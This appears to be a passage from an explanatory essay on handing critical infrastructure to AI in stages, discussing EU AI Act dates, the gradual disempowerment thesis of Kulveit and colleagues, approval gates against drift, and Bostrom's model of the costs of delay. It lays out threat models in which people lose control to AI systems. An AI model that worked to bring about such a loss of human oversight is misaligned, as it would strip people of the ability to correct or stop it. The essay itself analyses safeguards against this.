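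CISA and its partners are especially wary of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and many agents, and write that these "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment. They also warn that when an AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. However, the guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses individual operators, so ten grid companies could all follow it and still buy the same model.

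The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, keep technical records, and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign trained people to oversee them, and must suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a risk to health or safety.

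These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery and lifts.

Even then, the Act would cover only part of a handover like the one in the ten regions. An AI that helps keep the electricity grid within safe limits would probably count as high-risk, but food distribution and freight planning are not on the infrastructure list. Suppliers of listed infrastructure systems can generally assess their own compliance, so a regulator who wanted independent evidence at each gate would need other powers to demand it. The Act also doesn't limit how many regions can depend on one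 system.

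## Can a gradual handover also lose control, and what does delay cost?

Gates can stop a faulty AI system from spreading. They help less against a system that works well and passes every test but leaves people with less and less influence because nobody needs their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a society could lose control this way, through many small, sensible steps, without any AI seeking power.

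### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments serve people at least fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate control, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think a larger reason is that institutions can't run without people. About 60 per cent of America's GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Firms make what people want because people earn wages and spend them.

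Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them reasons to educate people and avoid provoking them too far. Kulveit and colleagues contrast them with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people's work, and a state run by AI might not.

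Carvalho's warning about governments that depend on AI companies for revenue applies here. A region that once raised £70 of every £100 in tax from wages might later raise only £20 from wages and £80 from its AI supplier. The supplier could then have more influence over the government than residents do, even though every resident still had a vote.

Culture has depended on people too. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems write and spread most of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could last much longer.

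In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

All this assumes that AI will eventually do nearly every job better or more cheaply than people. If the ten regions handed over only freight, residents would still do most other work and the government would still need them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but do not forecast how soon it would operate, so their paper is more useful for deciding what a government should watch for than for judging how worried it should be.

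### How the pressure spreads

The state could restrain the economy, and voters could restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same links can also carry harmful influence. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

The ten regions could follow a similar path. The freight AI replaces the planners, and driverless lorries replace the drivers. The drivers' union can no longer stop deliveries, so ministers listen to it less. The supplier spends some of its profits on lobbying and on advertisements that make human planning look wasteful. Few people object when the food office is denied money to keep its fallback planners. A few years later, a region fails the endurance test, and the government has no practical way to turn the supplier down.

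A remedy in one area can also put more strain on another. The government could tax the supplier and pay everyone an income, so people could still buy food. But they would then depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes, and the economy would serve them only as long as the state did. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain many feedback loops that make matters worse and almost none in which people notice and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have such different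 institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence.

This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring because Jedlička expects serious conflict instead and concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues add that police and armies equipped with AI might predict unrest and stop it early.

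History can support either side. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, pointed out in an interview with Rob Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and that kings became figureheads. But the English monarchy's loss of power was not entirely gradual, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

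Another objection is that people with loyal AI advisers would see the danger coming and prevent it. Kulveit replies in a follow-up essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, that companies and governments will probably build the most capable AI systems, and will have shaped whom those systems serve. He also complains that critics keep expecting some other part of society to solve the problem. Economists expect the state to redistribute income, and people who worry about the state expect culture or democracy to restrain it, but the state, culture and democracy all weaken together as people are needed less. He accepts that his argument matters most if no rapid loss of control happens first.

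*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the theory assumes institutions already serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, but the objection still affects which remedies would work. For example, better elections would do little for a region whose ministers already ignored the results.

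People could lose influence while they still hold their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects people's values less well, important work will change character even though a person still signs it. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo describes how institutions might come to treat human deliberation as an inefficiency and cut it. People would then lose the ability to deliberate, and eventually nobody could challenge the AI's decisions. This is theory, but the risk applies to any region that judges its food office by how fast it approves orders.

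### Drift and staged deployment

In gradual drift, many small choices add up to a handover that nobody decided on. This can look identical to staged deployment on a graph of how many decisions AI makes, but in staged deployment somebody can refuse each expansion.

Suppose a food office lets the AI place orders worth up to £1,000 without approval. Every quarter goes well, and after each one the manager raises the limit by 10 per cent. After six years the limit is about £9,850, and most orders go through unread. No single increase was large enough to need a gate. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, each decision to rely on AI makes acting without it slightly harder.

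A rule against drift therefore has to count the total change since the last gate. The law might require a new gate once the limit has doubled, which here would take two years. It could set similar triggers for the number of people still able to plan by hand and for the share of the region's food that AI allocates. Kulveit and colleagues propose comparable measures for a whole economy, including how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and what fraction of major company decisions they make.

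A gate also needs a fallback behind it. If refusing a tenth expansion would mean empty shops, the process is drift with paperwork.

### Can gates survive pressure?

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries that accept fewer limits may become richer and more powerful.

The cost of a gate depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose a haulier spends £95 million a year and charges £100 million. Its rivals adopt an AI that cuts their costs to £87 million, and they lower their prices to £92 million. If the haulier must match those prices while it waits at a gate, it loses £3 million a year. A £6 million reserve would cover its losses during a six-month test, but a three-year test would bankrupt it. If the same gate applied to every haulier, none could use the AI to undercut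 the others during the test, although foreign firms still might.

A government that runs food distribution is under less pressure, because shoppers can't switch to another country's warehouses. Gates should therefore last longer in public services with no direct competitor than in export industries or armed forces. That is fairly good news for the ten regions, because an irreversible failure in food or electricity supply would do some of the worst harm.

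Money already spent can make a gate less likely to stop a project, even when everyone is rational. Suppose a system will cost £1 billion and ministers expect it to bring £1.5 billion in benefits. Then a trial goes badly, and they reduce the estimate to £700 million, after allowing for possible failures. If they have spent £100 million, finishing will cost another £900 million and they should stop. If they have spent £800 million, finishing will cost only £200 million and they should continue. The same trial result would stop the project early but not late, and in practice ministers will also be reluctant to admit that they wasted £800 million. The most demanding tests should therefore come before the largest payments.

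Officials' careers also encourage a quick handover. A minister who will change jobs in two years gets the credit for moving quickly and leaves her successor to take the blame for a fault that appears in five. The United Arab Emirates has strengthened this incentive by judging ministers partly on speed. A government could instead give the handover decision to a regulator whose budget and promotions don't depend on approvals.

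A gradual handover would still need a check that the regulator sometimes refuses applications. A regulator that has approved all 40 applications it received may have had well-prepared applicants, or it may approve everything. Inspectors could find out by secretly submitting a system with a serious known fault.

### The cost of waiting

People can also die because gates delay deployment. Suppose an AI that manages medical deliveries and ambulances would save 200 lives a year in each of ten regions. If the government adds one region a year, starting immediately, the regions still waiting will miss a total of 45 years of use, and 9,000 people will die whom the AI would have saved. If it instead expands from one region to four and then to all ten in successive years, the total falls to 15 years and 3,000 deaths.

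Whether that is too many depends on the danger. If the system had a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would kill 50,000 people after a national launch, launching it everywhere at once would kill 5,000 people on average. The ten-year plan would then be worse than an immediate launch, even if it prevented all of those deaths. The three-year plan would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 60 per cent of them. Politicians may well choose the slower plan anyway, because deaths in a disaster are counted and investigated, while few people will ever know that an ambulance could have come sooner.

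The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much larger version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people should launch AI far more capable than themselves, a question more about developing such an AI than about handing it an economy. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

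He counts only the interests of people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he calculates that they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everybody, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research keeps reducing the risk, waiting may be better than either. In Bostrom's basic model, it pays to wait a little longer as long as

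r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

Here p is the current chance of catastrophe and r is the rate at which research reduces it, so the left side is the risk that waiting removes. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before superintelligence (one in 40) and m₁ after it (one in 1,400). The right side is the chance of dying during the wait and so missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small allowance for the life people enjoy while they wait. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the model gives these results.

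| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths when research is slow, and a long wait is unnecessary when research is very fast because the work is soon done. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best choice is often to pause for a few months or years just before launch, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. This reasoning applies well to a handover, since researchers should learn more from a year spent testing the finished food AI on a region's real data than from a year spent planning for an AI that doesn't exist yet.

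The 97 per cent figure depends on the extra 1,360 years of life, so it does not apply to handing over an economy. If better food distribution added one year to a life expectancy of 40, the same calculation would justify only about a 2.4 per cent risk of death. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The paper has still angered people who want AI development to slow down. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls it an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong expects people to quote the paper's surgery metaphor and forget its caveats. According to a reply there, concern for people now alive may be one part of a reasonable ethical view and is worth studying separately. But leaving out future generations makes a large difference, because they would lose everything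 if humanity went extinct and comparatively little from a few years' delay.

Interests differ even among living people. Bostrom notes that the old, the ill and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than the young and comfortable. Somebody waiting for a hospital bed in one of the ten regions might reasonably want the AI sooner than a healthy minister does.

### Rivals and sudden jumps

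Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A temporary pause might become permanent, since officials can always find a reason to wait another year.

How much a country loses by letting a rival go first depends on how AI improves. The forum post *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays roughly a year behind, but if AI begins to speed up its own development, the leader could pull many years ahead. A region that waits a year for better freight software loses a year's savings if progress is steady, but might never catch up if it accelerates this way. Ord is more hopeful than many about cooperation, and thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence as its dangers become clearer.

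Delay can also lead to a sudden change. Bostrom warns that if a pause stops AI development while chips and algorithms keep improving, progress may be explosive when the pause ends, and people will have had no practice with weaker systems. A national ban on using AI could have a similar effect even if development continued. Suppose the ten regions ban AI from food distribution for ten years while it improves elsewhere. Then a harvest fails, and a frightened government hands food distribution in all ten regions to a foreign system within a month. This is a strong argument against a long ban but a weaker one against staging, because under staging one or two regions would have been using AI throughout, and people there would know some of its faults.

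### Is adoption slow anyway?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt such a rush is likely. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies must build useful products with it, and people must then change how they work. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff to benefit from it.

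They expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to detect sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having found the illness first. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand each trial only as quickly as safety allowed.

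If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, gates add less delay than they seem to, since much of the delay would happen without them. But their figures on use are old. In the August 2024 survey they cite, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

The United Arab Emirates provides a partial check from 2026. Its two-year target for AI agents is far shorter than the decades electrification took, but its federal agents mostly help staff. So far, this fits the essay's distinction between having a technology and reorganising work around it. The target also shows that a government can at least try to move much faster than the historical average.

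Working hours are a poor measure of a handover. A few hundred people may control a whole country's electricity, and replacing all of them would hardly change the country's total working hours. So AI could spread slowly through most offices, and a single decision could still give it the most dangerous posts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to prevent this, but governments can loosen or postpone rules, as the European Union did in 2026 with its duties for high-risk AI.

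Their main advice is to build resilience, which broadly means the ability to withstand and recover from failures whose form nobody can predict. They oppose drastic measures to control superintelligence because they think these measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Kulveit and colleagues, who fear a far more capable AI, want to keep human influence strong while institutions still depend on it. In the ten regions, both groups would favour paying to keep planners in practice and private wholesalers in business. They would disagree about whether that is enough once AI can do everyone's jobs, including the planners' and wholesalers', better than people can.
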